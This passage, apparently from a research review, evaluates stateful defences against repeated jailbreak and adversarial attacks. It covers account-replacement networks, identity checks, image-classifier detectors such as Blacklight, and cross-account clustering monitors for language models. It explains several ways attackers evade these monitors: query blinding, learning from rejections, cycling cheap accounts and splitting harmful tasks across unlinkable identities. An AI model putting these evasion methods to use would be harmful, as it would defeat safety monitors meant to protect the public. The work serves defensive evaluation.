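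The developers got access through commercial resellers. Anthropic describes networks of accounts spread across its own API and several cloud platforms, in which a new account replaces each banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation requests harder to spot.

This is strong evidence that banning accounts one at a time doesn't stop a well-funded organisation. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges with only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each. OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

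Someone searching for a jailbreak, though, might not get 670 attempts from each account. The distillation requests were mostly about coding, data analysis and reasoning, and many looked harmless one at a time. Someone who repeatedly asks for help with a biological weapon is likely to be flagged much sooner. The three developers also had far more money and staff than most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot. The networks are therefore evidence that some actors can replace thousands of accounts, but not of a typical price or number of attempts per account.

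The same campaigns show that linking accounts can work. Anthropic connected the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata, payment methods and synchronised timing. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and discovered the MiniMax campaign while that campaign was still running. By then the MiniMax accounts had already made many of the campaign's more than 13 million requests. Investigating afterwards may be enough to identify a company that is copying a model, but it is too late to stop an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer.

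These networks also account for very little of the rise in Anthropic's ban counts. All 24,000 accounts would make up about 0.2% of the 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026.

### The case for identity checks

A service can sharply raise the cost of replacing a banned account by asking users to prove their identity. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), said the checks applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse.

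The argument for such checks is strongest where causing serious harm takes many answers. Suppose someone needs 200 answers to complete a dangerous project, and the monitoring catches each request with a probability of 2%. If the first catch leads to a ban and the person cannot return, even this weak monitoring has about a 98% chance of stopping them before they finish. If they can return under a new name each time, they will be caught about four times on average and need only about five accounts to finish the project.

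Real checks fall between those cases, because an attacker can steal or borrow another person's identity. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised identities among trusted users. But a passport and a face are harder to obtain than a 26-cent phone number, and using someone else's identity adds to the legal risk. The high phone-verification prices in Japan and Australia also suggest that identity checks raise an attacker's costs, although SIM cards are expensive there too, and the averages don't show how much of the difference comes from the identification rules.

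OpenAI uses identity checks to grant extra access as well as to keep people out. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets organisations and individuals verify themselves and apply for permission to do defensive security work that the general service restricts. When OpenAI tested Astra on writing working demonstrations of security flaws, it completed 2.4% of tasks under the normal safeguards and 92% with the programme's Daybreak Blue access. A developer that can verify some users can therefore be much stricter with the rest without blocking all legitimate security work. Verified accounts are also more valuable to steal, which is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using this access.

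### What identity checks cost

Some legitimate users cannot pass the checks. Anthropic accepts physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but it rejects digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents, so someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no acceptable ID. People with valid documents can still be ineligible. OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, and in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a biology researcher complains of being unable to apply for trusted access as an individual. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but the rule probably excludes many independent researchers and members of laboratories that haven't applied.

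The checks also create a new store of sensitive data. A separate company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie for Anthropic. Anthropic promises not to train models on this data, and its contract lets Persona use it only for verification and fraud prevention. Anthropic's staff can still look up the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists facial geometry templates, which the law in some places, including Illinois, treats as biometric data.

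TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported users' worries about how the companies would store and use the data, and Business Today quoted one user who compared the policy to *1984*. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their employers, and some of them will ask fewer questions if their passport is attached to the account. Providers could easily overlook this loss because people who stay away don't file complaints.

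Checking every user's identity would impose all of these burdens on millions of people who never ask for anything dangerous. Checking only after suspicious activity is much less burdensome, but it comes too late to stop someone who succeeds before being flagged. Asking for identification before granting access to the most dangerous capabilities seems the better compromise, because only a small group has to give up privacy and the check comes before the first answer. It works only if the general service withholds those capabilities, which an evaluator can test with an unverified account.

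If a service checks identity, the evaluator should record in the inventory when it does so (at sign-up, before giving access to particular capabilities, or after flagging an account) and whether it compares new applicants with people it has already banned. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention such a comparison. Without one, a banned user could in principle pass the check again with the same passport.

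## What stateful detection on image classifiers achieved and how it failed

Stateful detection has a longer history on image classifiers than on language models. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". An attacker tries to make an adversarial example, a picture changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which the classifier mislabels. Researchers have proposed stateful detectors for these attacks since 2019, and other researchers have broken several of them. Evaluators of jailbreak defences can learn from how these detectors looked much stronger than they were.

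### Why the attacks repeat themselves

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can calculate which small change would push a picture towards the wrong label. An outsider can only send pictures and read the labels, so has to estimate that change by trial and error. The outsider usually sends many copies of the picture, each altered slightly at random, and uses the labels to work out which direction of change seems likely to lead to the wrong label. The outsider then changes the picture a little in that direction and repeats, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of queries.

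*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) explains why the attacker can't just make these queries less alike. The random copies have to stay close to the current picture, because a distant copy would reveal little about how the classifier behaves near that picture, and each step has to be small. The service therefore receives thousands of versions of almost the same picture. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) later measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that successive attack pictures were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

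A detector can exploit this pattern by checking whether someone keeps sending nearly the same picture, which few ordinary users do. It doesn't need to be able to recognise an adversarial example.

### A detector that counts near-copies

Chen and colleagues assume a service on which every user needs an account, and each account costs something to open, such as a phone number or a valid credit card. Their detector works as follows:

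1. An encoder, which is a small neural network, converts each incoming picture into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened version of it, and different lists to unrelated pictures.
2. The service stores these lists separately for each account, either for a fixed time or up to a fixed number of queries.
3. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and averages their distances from it.
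4. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector flags the picture as part of an attack.
5. The service closes the account and clears its history.

In symbols, the detector calculates

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\lVert E(x)-E(x_i)\rVert_2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$ are the nearest earlier pictures. A low value means that the user has already sent at least 50 pictures much like this one.

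Comparing raw pixels would be simpler, but a slight rotation changes so many pixel values that an attacker could easily avoid detection. Storing the encoder's lists also takes less space than storing the images, and the service doesn't have to keep users' images longer than necessary.

The threshold determines how many innocent users the detector flags. Chen and colleagues chose it so that a random stream of ordinary pictures would produce 0.1% false positives. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary queries a day could mistakenly close as many as 1,000 accounts a day, and the researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. They chose 50 neighbours because using more allows a looser threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the benefit levels off at about 50. Using more also delays the first possible detection, since the detector can't act until the history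 contains that many pictures.

### One detection for every 51 queries

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. They first ran two existing attacks unmodified. The Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the NES attack needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks found an adversarial example every time, but an attacker would have needed a new account after each detection.

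The detector performed identically on both attacks, although the second seems to have been far easier to catch. It needs 50 stored pictures before it can judge the next one, and the history restarts empty after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51. The table compares this maximum with the reported counts for the two original attacks and for two versions in which the attacker disguised the queries.

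| Attack | Average queries | Most detections possible | Detections reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, unchanged | 14,720 | 288 | 288 |
| NES, unchanged | 325,200 | 6,376 | 6,377 |
| NES, disguised by changing brightness | 13,500 | 264 | 264 |
| NES, disguised by a trained network | 13,400 | 262 | 97 |

The first three rows show the maximum possible number of detections, apart from a rounding difference of one. Every account in these rows lasted exactly 51 queries, so the number of detections reflects only the length of the attack. An attack that needed a tenth as many queries would need a tenth as many accounts, even if the detector still caught it at every opportunity.

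### Disguising the queries

The last two rows come from a strategy that Chen and colleagues call query blinding, in which the attacker alters each picture before sending it. The alteration has to be large enough that the detector doesn't match the queries to one another, but small enough that the attacker can still infer from the answer how the classifier would have labelled the original.

Chen and colleagues tried to evade the detector with eight ordinary image edits, including rotation, cropping and added noise, but it still caught nearly every attack as often as it could. The edits also made the attack less effective. It succeeded only 55% of the time with brightness changes, the best result of the eight, and never with one kind of noise.

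With a neural network trained to produce the disguises, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and was detected 97 times, so each account lasted about 138 queries instead of 51. The encoder still made a large difference. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels caught the same attack only 12 times.

The figure of 97 accounts per adversarial example is probably too low. It is an average over only the successful attacks, and about a quarter of attacks failed. An attacker can't tell in advance which attacks will fail, and loses accounts on those too.

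This detector also cannot catch an attacker who trains a separate classifier, finds an adversarial example there, and sends the target only the finished picture, because this leaves no series of similar queries. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained to resist such pictures. In their test, this training cut the error rate on one set of these pictures from 73.8% to 14.4%, but nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

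### The $1,500 estimate

Chen and colleagues also estimated what it would take to carry out the attack from a single account without triggering the detector. They imagined an attacker who somehow knows which query would cause the next detection. If the service stores each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can stop just before that query and send 10,000 unrelated pictures to push the attack queries out of the history.

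The best attack would have to do this 97 times, which takes about 970,000 queries. Google's image service then charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so the total is

$$97 \times 10{,}000 \times \frac{\$1.50}{1{,}000} = \$1{,}455,$$

or about $1,500. Without the defence, the attack would cost about $20. If the service instead remembers queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times for the history to expire, which takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year.

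The defence is cheap by comparison. Storing 10,000 queries per user would cost less than a tenth of a cent a month. Even for a user who sent 1,800 pictures a minute nonstop, storage under the 100-hour rule would cost only about 14 cents a month.

However, $1,500 is what the attack costs if the attacker never loses an account. The attacker could instead lose 97 accounts and replace them for about $25, at 26 cents each, the average American price of a phone verification given earlier. With $20 for the queries, the attack would cost about $45. Replacing an account may cost much more than a phone verification, but losing the accounts is cheaper unless each replacement costs more than about $15.

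### Delaying the ban

A ban also gives the attacker information. If the service bans an account at the 51st picture, the attacker learns that it was too similar to the previous 50. By getting enough accounts banned, the attacker could work out what the secret encoder treats as similar. Chen and colleagues calculate that a well-planned series of queries would reveal about 5.6 bits per account, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. They expect the attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn enough this way.

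The service can reveal less by waiting before it closes the account. Suppose it closes flagged accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256. An account flagged at query 51 and one flagged at query 60 would both close at query 64, and the attacker couldn't tell them apart. If no user makes more than $2^{20}$ queries (about a million), there are only 21 possible closing points, so each closure reveals at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. However, an attacker may get up to twice as many queries from each account and therefore need only half as many accounts.

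Chen and colleagues also suggest closing accounts only at query counts spaced 10% apart. The attacker would then gain at most 10% more queries per account, and the best attack would still need about 88 accounts. But each closure could reveal up to 6.7 bits, compared with the 5.6 bits they estimate for an immediate ban, so their calculation doesn't show that this second schedule would reveal less.

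Delay is riskier against jailbreaks than against these long image attacks, because any one of the extra requests could produce the harmful answer.

### One history for every account

The Blacklight paper assumes that accounts are too cheap for bans to work. It cites studies showing that online attackers commonly run many fake accounts, and assumes that an attacker who loses one continues the attack from another. An attacker with free accounts could even send 50 pictures from each and never trigger Chen and colleagues' detector.

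Blacklight therefore keeps one history for all accounts, so that switching accounts doesn't help. It also rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the account, partly because a ban makes each false positive more harmful, as Li and colleagues note. They also considered sending attackers misleading labels, but this would take more computation and record-keeping.

A shared history is much larger than a single user's, so Blacklight needs a faster way to compare pictures. It rounds the pixel values coarsely and converts each short stretch of pixels into a hash, a code that changes completely if the rounded pixels change at all. It keeps 50 hashes as the picture's fingerprint and rejects a new picture if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one earlier picture. It uses a secret random value in the calculation so that outsiders can't work out the fingerprints. Searching 100,000 stored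 fingerprints takes a few milliseconds.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It usually flagged an attack within seven queries, although it needed up to 48 on average to flag the slow-moving Boundary attack. When it rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries.

The Blacklight paper also compared its detector with Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, using five attacks. Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of the queries in each attack, while Blacklight flagged 69% in the Boundary attack and at least 96% in the other four. Attackers who continued after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' detector and never against Blacklight.

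This comparison isn't entirely fair to the older detector, which can't flag more than one query in 51 (1.96%) because it clears the history after each detection. Its designers expected attackers to lose an account with each flag, but the attackers in this comparison carried on as if accounts were free. The experiment shows that Blacklight is far better when accounts cost nothing. If each account cost $50, a flag on every 51st query might deter an attacker more than having nearly every query rejected.

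Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight against adaptive attackers who added noise, edited the pictures or took larger steps. Blacklight still detected every successful attack, but an attack counted as detected if even one of its queries was flagged. One flag would be enough for a service that bans at the first offence, but Blacklight only rejects the flagged query.

Another test used an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for Blacklight to clear its history, which it does about once a day. The fastest attack needed 1,125 queries over 1,092 days, or roughly three years. This attacker never changed the queries in response to the rejections.

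### What attackers learn from rejections

Three years later, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that this omission mattered. The detector rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones, so an attacker can work out from its replies how different the queries need to be. The attacker can then avoid most rejections and still get the information the attack needs.

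Feng and colleagues tested this idea with six attacks on four defences: Chen and colleagues' detector, Blacklight, PIHA (an image detector that works on similar principles), and a malware detector for industrial devices. Against the strongest defence, the attack success rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100%, and for each of the four, at least one attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. The defences ran normally throughout, and the query counts include the queries the attacker used to learn about the defence.

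The adapted attacks were also cheap. On CIFAR-10, the standard NES attack never succeeded against Blacklight. The adapted version succeeded 99% of the time with about 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 on an undefended classifier. At typical prices, evading these defences added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an attack. Li and colleagues' estimate of three years was correct for the attacker they tested but did not cover adapted attacks.

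The results varied more than the headline figures suggest. One standard attack beat the malware detector 91% of the time without adaptation. On ImageNet, three of the six adapted attacks succeeded only 38% to 50% of the time against Blacklight. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, so one attack with a success rate near 100% is enough to defeat a defence.

Chen and colleagues' detector failed in a simpler way. Feng and colleagues checked whether the service was banning accounts, then ran standard attacks across several of them. The attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average, compared with 288 in the original Boundary test. The detector was as effective as before, since the query counts still fit the rule of about 51 queries per account, but the newer attacks needed far fewer queries. Some of the drop came from easier goals, because several of the new attacks accepted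 any wrong label, while Chen and colleagues had required a particular one. Most of it did not, because two of the new attacks had the same goal as the original test and also received only labels, and they needed 19 and 21 accounts.

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. A stricter threshold raised false positives from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Two other widely used ways of fingerprinting images made almost no difference. When Blacklight was combined with PIHA, the attacks still succeeded 63% to 95% of the time, because the attacker can treat the combination as a single defence and learn from its replies in the same way. In a preliminary test, the attack approach also succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight on a text classifier.

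A service could try to remove the feedback by returning random labels instead of rejections. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker might detect the randomness by studying many replies. A more basic problem is that a random label is usually wrong, so an image classifier that returns one may give the attacker a misclassified picture without further effort.

### Why a stricter threshold isn't enough

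These attacks exploit a general limit of similarity detectors. If a detector flags only near-identical pictures, attackers can evade it by spreading their queries a little further apart, but if it also flags less similar ones, it starts to catch ordinary users who send similar pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues proved a version of this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

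Their simplest model rounds each picture to the nearest point on a grid, and flags a picture if an earlier one rounded to the same point. Let $q$ be the chance that the attacker's random change moves a picture from the centre of its grid cell into another cell. A step in their proof gives

$$\text{detection rate} \le 1-q\,(1-\text{false-positive rate}).$$

If $q$ is 0.9, a detector with 0.1% false positives can catch at most about 10% of these queries. Allowing 10% false positives would raise the limit to 19%. Spreading the attack queries more widely increases $q$, which lowers the limit.

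Hooda and colleagues extend the result to detectors that measure distance instead of rounding. The extended result also gives only an upper limit, which is close to 100% for ordinary attacks because their queries are much closer together than normal pictures. The proof therefore doesn't explain by itself why a particular detector failed, and the measurements are more informative. When the researchers tested the fingerprints from Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million ordinary pictures, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary ones. Spreading the attack queries further apart made the trade-off worse for the defender.

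Spacing queries widely also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of how to change the image, so each step made less progress. A detector can therefore be useful even if attackers can evade it, as long as evading it makes the attack much slower. The rise from 900 to 1,540 queries suggests that Blacklight didn't slow that attack nearly enough.

### Later detectors

Three newer detectors look for patterns that remain when the attacker spreads the queries out. Their designers report that all three did much better against Feng and colleagues' attack.

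*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new picture to the most similar earlier one and examines the resulting network. An attack produces a tree in which queries cluster around one picture, then move a step forward and cluster again, whereas ordinary pictures are mostly unconnected. Feng and colleagues' attack succeeded 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The average false-positive rate was 0.04% in tests where attack queries made up 1% of the traffic.

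The detector examines only networks of more than 15 pictures and typically flagged an attack after about 20 queries, so shorter attacks can escape it. It did worst against one attack on CIFAR-10, which succeeded 20% of the time and sometimes finished within ten queries. This weakness would matter for jailbreaks, since some users succeed within a few attempts. The designers tested the detector against two adaptive strategies, query blinding and a method from Feng and colleagues. Both predate the detector, so neither was designed to hide the tree.

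Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, look at the changes between successive pictures. Suppose an attacker sends three copies of one picture with random disturbances $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. In pictures with thousands of pixels, random disturbances are almost exactly at right angles to one another and have nearly the same length $r$. The angle $\theta$ between the first change and the second is then predictable:

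$$\cos\theta=\frac{(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)}{\lVert u_2-u_1\rVert\,\lVert u_3-u_2\rVert}\approx\frac{-r^2}{2r^2}=-\frac{1}{2}.$$

The original picture and the size of the disturbances both cancel out, so making the disturbances larger, which helped attackers evade Blacklight, doesn't change this value. Ordinary pictures, by contrast, give widely scattered values. A small neural network checks whether the last 256 values look like an attack.

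Four versions of Feng and colleagues' attack succeeded 0% to 5% of the time against this detector. Park and colleagues also tested the detector's particular weakness by mixing unrelated ordinary pictures into the series of attack queries. The detector caught every attack with up to 1.5 ordinary pictures per attack query, about 80% with two, and almost none with ten. The researchers then added a filter that removes unrelated pictures before the analysis, which brought detection back above 99%. That result is encouraging, but they tested the filter against the same mixing attack that led them to add it. An attacker who knew about the filter might choose the extra pictures differently.

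Their false-positive tests are unusually informative because they include legitimate users who send similar pictures. The detector's false-positive rate was zero on shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.03% on ImageNet, but 18% on successive film frames, where Blacklight's was 25% and PIHA's 26%. A service that tested only the shuffled pictures would have missed this problem.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, designed their detector to distinguish attackers from legitimate users who also send similar pictures. It first collects similar pictures, then checks whether the classifier's confidence in its original label follows a pattern over time. During an attack, the confidence tends to drift because each query depends on earlier answers. Frames from a security camera may also look alike, but the classifier's confidence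 does not drift in this way across them.

In a test that included camera frames, this detector caught essentially all the attack queries. Its average false-positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight at its standard settings. However, Lee and colleagues define the rate in this test as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, while most of the other studies use the share of harmless queries that were flagged. If a service received 10,000 harmless queries and 100 attack queries, and flagged 6 of the harmless ones and 94 of the attacks, the rate would be 6% by the first definition and 0.06% by the second. The 6% therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.04% for the 2024 detector.

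Lee and colleagues report that their detector withstands Feng and colleagues' attack. They also tested another attack designed to evade Blacklight, and they found a new way to evade Blacklight that needs much less probing than Feng and colleagues' method. Researchers were still finding weaknesses in Blacklight six years after its publication, which is another reason to be cautious about the new detectors.

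All three look better than Blacklight, but the evidence for them resembles the evidence for Blacklight in 2020. In each case the designers tested their own detector, mostly against attacks developed for earlier detectors. Park and colleagues went furthest, because they looked for and found an attack specific to their design.

### Rules for testing a stateful detector

Testers should give the attacker every reply that a real user would receive, including rejections, warnings and bans, and let the attacker adapt to them. The detector should run throughout the test, and queries used to learn about it should count towards the attacker's total. Blacklight passed several adaptive tests because none of them used the information in its rejections. Ideally, someone other than the detector's designers should look for the attack, using a detailed description of the detector.

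Evaluators should test the detector together with the service's response to a flag. If a service "detected 100% of attacks", it could have closed each account at the first flag, or each attacker could have lost one query and continued. The evaluator should measure how often attacks succeed when the service responds as it normally would, and report how many queries an attacker gets before each flag. If the detector clears its history after a flag, the report should also give the maximum possible number of flags. Without that number, readers might think 97 detections in 13,400 queries is a strong result, even though the detector missed almost two-thirds of its opportunities.

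Evaluators should give the date and the name of the attack with any estimate of how many accounts an attacker needs, because better attacks cut that number from hundreds to about 20 against the same detector. They should repeat the test when a more efficient attack appears, and count the accounts lost in failed attempts. They should also compare the cost of avoiding detection with the cost of accepting bans, because an attacker can choose whichever is cheaper.

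Tests need to measure false positives with the same detector and threshold used for the attack results. The test traffic should include legitimate sources of similar queries, such as film editors and security cameras for image classifiers, and the report should state what the false positive rate is a percentage of. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be someone who repeatedly rewords a legitimate question because the earlier answers didn't help.

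## Detecting related jailbreak attempts across accounts

The image detectors treated a run of near-identical pictures as a sign of an attack, because few ordinary users send them. This method mostly fails with text. Sabolić and colleagues point out that people can reword a request freely, so a detector has to compare the meaning of requests instead of their wording. Honest users also often send similar requests. Thousands of students may ask a chatbot about the same exam question in one week, and a detector that blocked every large group of similar requests would block those students. Because one attacker can spread attempts over many accounts, the detector also has to compare requests from all users, which gives it far more honest requests to mistake for part of an attack.

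Text detectors therefore tend to use similarity only to group requests for examination, and then use a language model to read and judge each group. They compare meanings with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

### How a clustering monitor works

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor to catch hackers who split a job among many accounts so that each conversation looks like ordinary engineering work. It handles each new request as follows:

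1. A standard monitor, which is a language model that sees only the current conversation, gives the request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers, $e_t$.
3. The system compares $e_t$ with the centre of each cluster, a group of similar earlier conversations, and picks the closest. If even that cluster isn't similar enough, the conversation starts a new one.
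4. The system stores the conversation and its score in the cluster, leaves out exact duplicates, and updates the cluster's centre.
5. The system escalates the case if the request's own score is high but not high enough for an immediate refusal, or if the cluster has collected enough suspicious conversations.
6. A second language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together with the current one, and allows or refuses the request.

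In symbols, step 3 picks the cluster

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\,\langle e_t,c_j\rangle,$$

where $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product, which is larger for more similar lists. A new cluster starts if the largest value falls below a threshold.

The second condition in step 5 lets the monitor catch an attack that no single conversation reveals. The cluster's $k$ highest scores must add up to more than a set total, and at least $k$ conversations must each score above a minimum. Suppose $k$ is 4, the total is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.3 (all invented values). Four conversations on four accounts that score 0.4 each would add up to 1.6 and trigger a review, although a monitor that scored them one at a time might let them all through. A hundred conversations that score 0.1 each would not trigger a review, because none of them scores above the minimum.

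The second model is instructed to give more weight to a pattern that appears in several sessions than to repetition within one session. It is also instructed not to refuse just because people mention vulnerabilities or security exercises, since security staff do so every day.

The monitor stays fast because it compares each request with cluster centres instead of every stored conversation. With a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, it would make 5,000 comparisons per request. Only escalated requests wait for the second model. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the response time for about 99% of requests stayed close to that of the standard monitor alone.

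### What grouping added

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues first built an attack that was hard to catch. They gave a weaker model difficult hacking exercises that it could not solve by itself, and let it hand disguised pieces of the work to a stronger model in separate conversations. With this help, the weaker model solved about 37% of the exercises. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, though it caught nearly every attack of an earlier kind that kept the pieces in one conversation.

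They then hid the attacks among harmless conversations about coding and web tasks, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused any request.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positives |
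|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | With grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 to 1 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 to 1 | With grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 to 1 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 to 1, looser threshold | With grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 to 1, looser threshold | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Grouping helped in every comparison. In the last pair, the monitor with grouping caught the same share of attacks but interrupted half as many harmless conversations.

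Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't isolate this effect, because the gaps were measured at different false-positive rates. They are 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and 11 points in the heavier traffic. To catch a similar share of attacks in the heavier traffic, the grouping monitor had to interrupt more harmless conversations. A large chatbot service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the test doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain at that ratio.

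Heavy traffic also limits what the service can safely do with a detection. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. Refusing a flagged request may be reasonable, but closing every flagged account would punish more honest users than attackers.

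The monitor also caught attacks sooner. Brown and colleagues counted the harmful steps an attacker completed before the first refusal, and if an attack was missed, they counted all of its steps. In the heavier traffic, this count fell from 37.2 with the standard monitor to 25.4 with grouping. The two setups may not have had equal false-positive rates, so a looser threshold could explain part of the gain. Stopping a long hacking operation after 25 steps can prevent most of the damage, but it would be no use against someone who needs a single dangerous answer and gets it on the tenth attempt.

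### Repeated jailbreaks

Brown and colleagues were surprised to find that their monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Six testers, who could see the monitor's scores and clusters, attacked successive versions of it for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. Testers looking for a jailbreak tended to reuse variants of the same attempt even after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as related attempts built up in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation raised the rate of flags only at first.

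The testers also found that the monitor sometimes split one attack between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and kept ambiguous conversations in memory for too long, which caused false positives. Brown and colleagues changed it to consider several nearby clusters at once and to show the second model only the most suspicious entries. The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the second model, but it kept changing during the exercise, so that figure combines results from several versions.

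Sabolić and colleagues tested grouping requests against automated jailbreak searches. Their version of the monitor sends a cluster to the second model once it contains five different requests, whether or not they look suspicious. If the second model judges the cluster harmful, the service blocks every later request that falls in it. Otherwise the second model reviews it again at 11 requests, 23, 47, and so on, so a cluster of 10,000 harmless requests needs only eleven reviews.

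The test used 35 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection, most of them chosen because they are hard to jailbreak. Sabolić and colleagues ran two existing attacks unmodified. The boundary-point search of Davies and colleagues made up to 250,000 queries per behaviour. PAIR, an older method in which a language model revises the prompt after each failure, made up to 9,600 queries. Sabolić and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that sends many different prompts and ignores the replies.

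| | Classifier alone | Classifier with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary-point search, success | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, success | 80% | 9% |
| Many prompts, replies ignored, success | 60% | 11% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

The second model flagged the boundary-point search's clusters within a few queries for every behaviour. After that, the attacker received only blocks, so the search had no useful feedback. The search also failed on ten easier behaviours, although it had broken all ten within about 12,000 queries when the classifier worked alone.

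PAIR's 9% success rate depends on how much effort the attacker and defender make. With better tuning, the rate rose to about 26%, and with ten times as many queries it reached 49%. Sabolić and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier's instructions, which cut the tuned attack's success rate to 0% in a test on 15 behaviours without blocking more harmless requests.

Attackers who adapted to the grouping restored the success rate to as much as 100%. The low figures in the table therefore apply only to people who run a standard attack without adjusting it to the defence. They may well include many real attackers, but a developer can't assume that.

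Two features of the test also limit what an evaluator can conclude from it. The runs that produced the success rates contained no harmless traffic, and Brown and colleagues' monitor did worse as harmless traffic increased. The defender had no account information and could not ban anyone. A real service could combine grouping with bans, and an attacker who lost an account after every few flags might give up long before finding a way around the clusters.

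The rise in blocked harmless requests is a serious drawback. On a service with a million honest requests a day, mistaken blocks would rise from 3,500 to 35,000. The share of harmless requests blocked would probably be higher in real traffic, because Sabolić and colleagues removed borderline prompts, such as those with mild profanity or role-play, from the 560,144 they used. Adjusting the similarity threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, much as it did for images. A low threshold puts honest requests into clusters that the second model then flags, and a high one splits the attack across many small clusters.

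### What an ideal monitor still can't see

Grouping requests by meaning works worst when the requests in an attack have little in common and honest people ask for the same things. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, with an attacker who splits a harmful task into parts the service would permit, requests them through accounts the service can't link, and combines the answers elsewhere.

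The analysis assumes an ideal monitor, to give the defender as many advantages as possible. This monitor sees the full history of requests, has unlimited computing power, and knows exactly which requests the service can link through accounts, timing and other records. It also recognises perfectly what each request would provide, but it doesn't see what people do with the answers outside the service.

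Suppose three accounts each ask for a different part of a harmful task. One person might control all three and plan to combine the answers, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each want one part for an innocent reason. The wording, accounts, times and order could be identical in both cases, so any monitor has to treat them the same way. Allowing all three requests would let the attacker succeed, but refusing any of them would turn away an innocent person if the accounts belonged to strangers.

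Analysing the requests more closely doesn't help, because they are the same in both cases. Classifier scores, draft answers and the model's internal activity would therefore be the same too.

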